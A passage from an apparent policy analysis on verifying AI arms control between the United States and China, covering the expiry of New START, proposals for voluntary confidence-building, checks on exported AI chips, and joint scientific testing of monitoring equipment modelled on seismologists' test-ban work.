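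Nuclear arms control has weakened as well. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. It had allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but these stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The expiry has no legal effect on AI, but the treaty was the main modern example of rivals inspecting each other's most important weapons. China was never a party, so China and the United States have no comparable experience of inspecting each other's nuclear forces.

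Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control and that governments could begin with voluntary measures to build confidence, such as sharing information about military AI research. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes using checks on exported chips as a trial of inspection methods, though China would see them as enforcement of American restrictions. Daley proposes that scientists from both countries test monitoring equipment together before their governments start negotiating. Seismologists did this for nuclear tests, and their work became part of the verification system for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions. It took them two decades, and neither the United States nor China has ratified the treaty.
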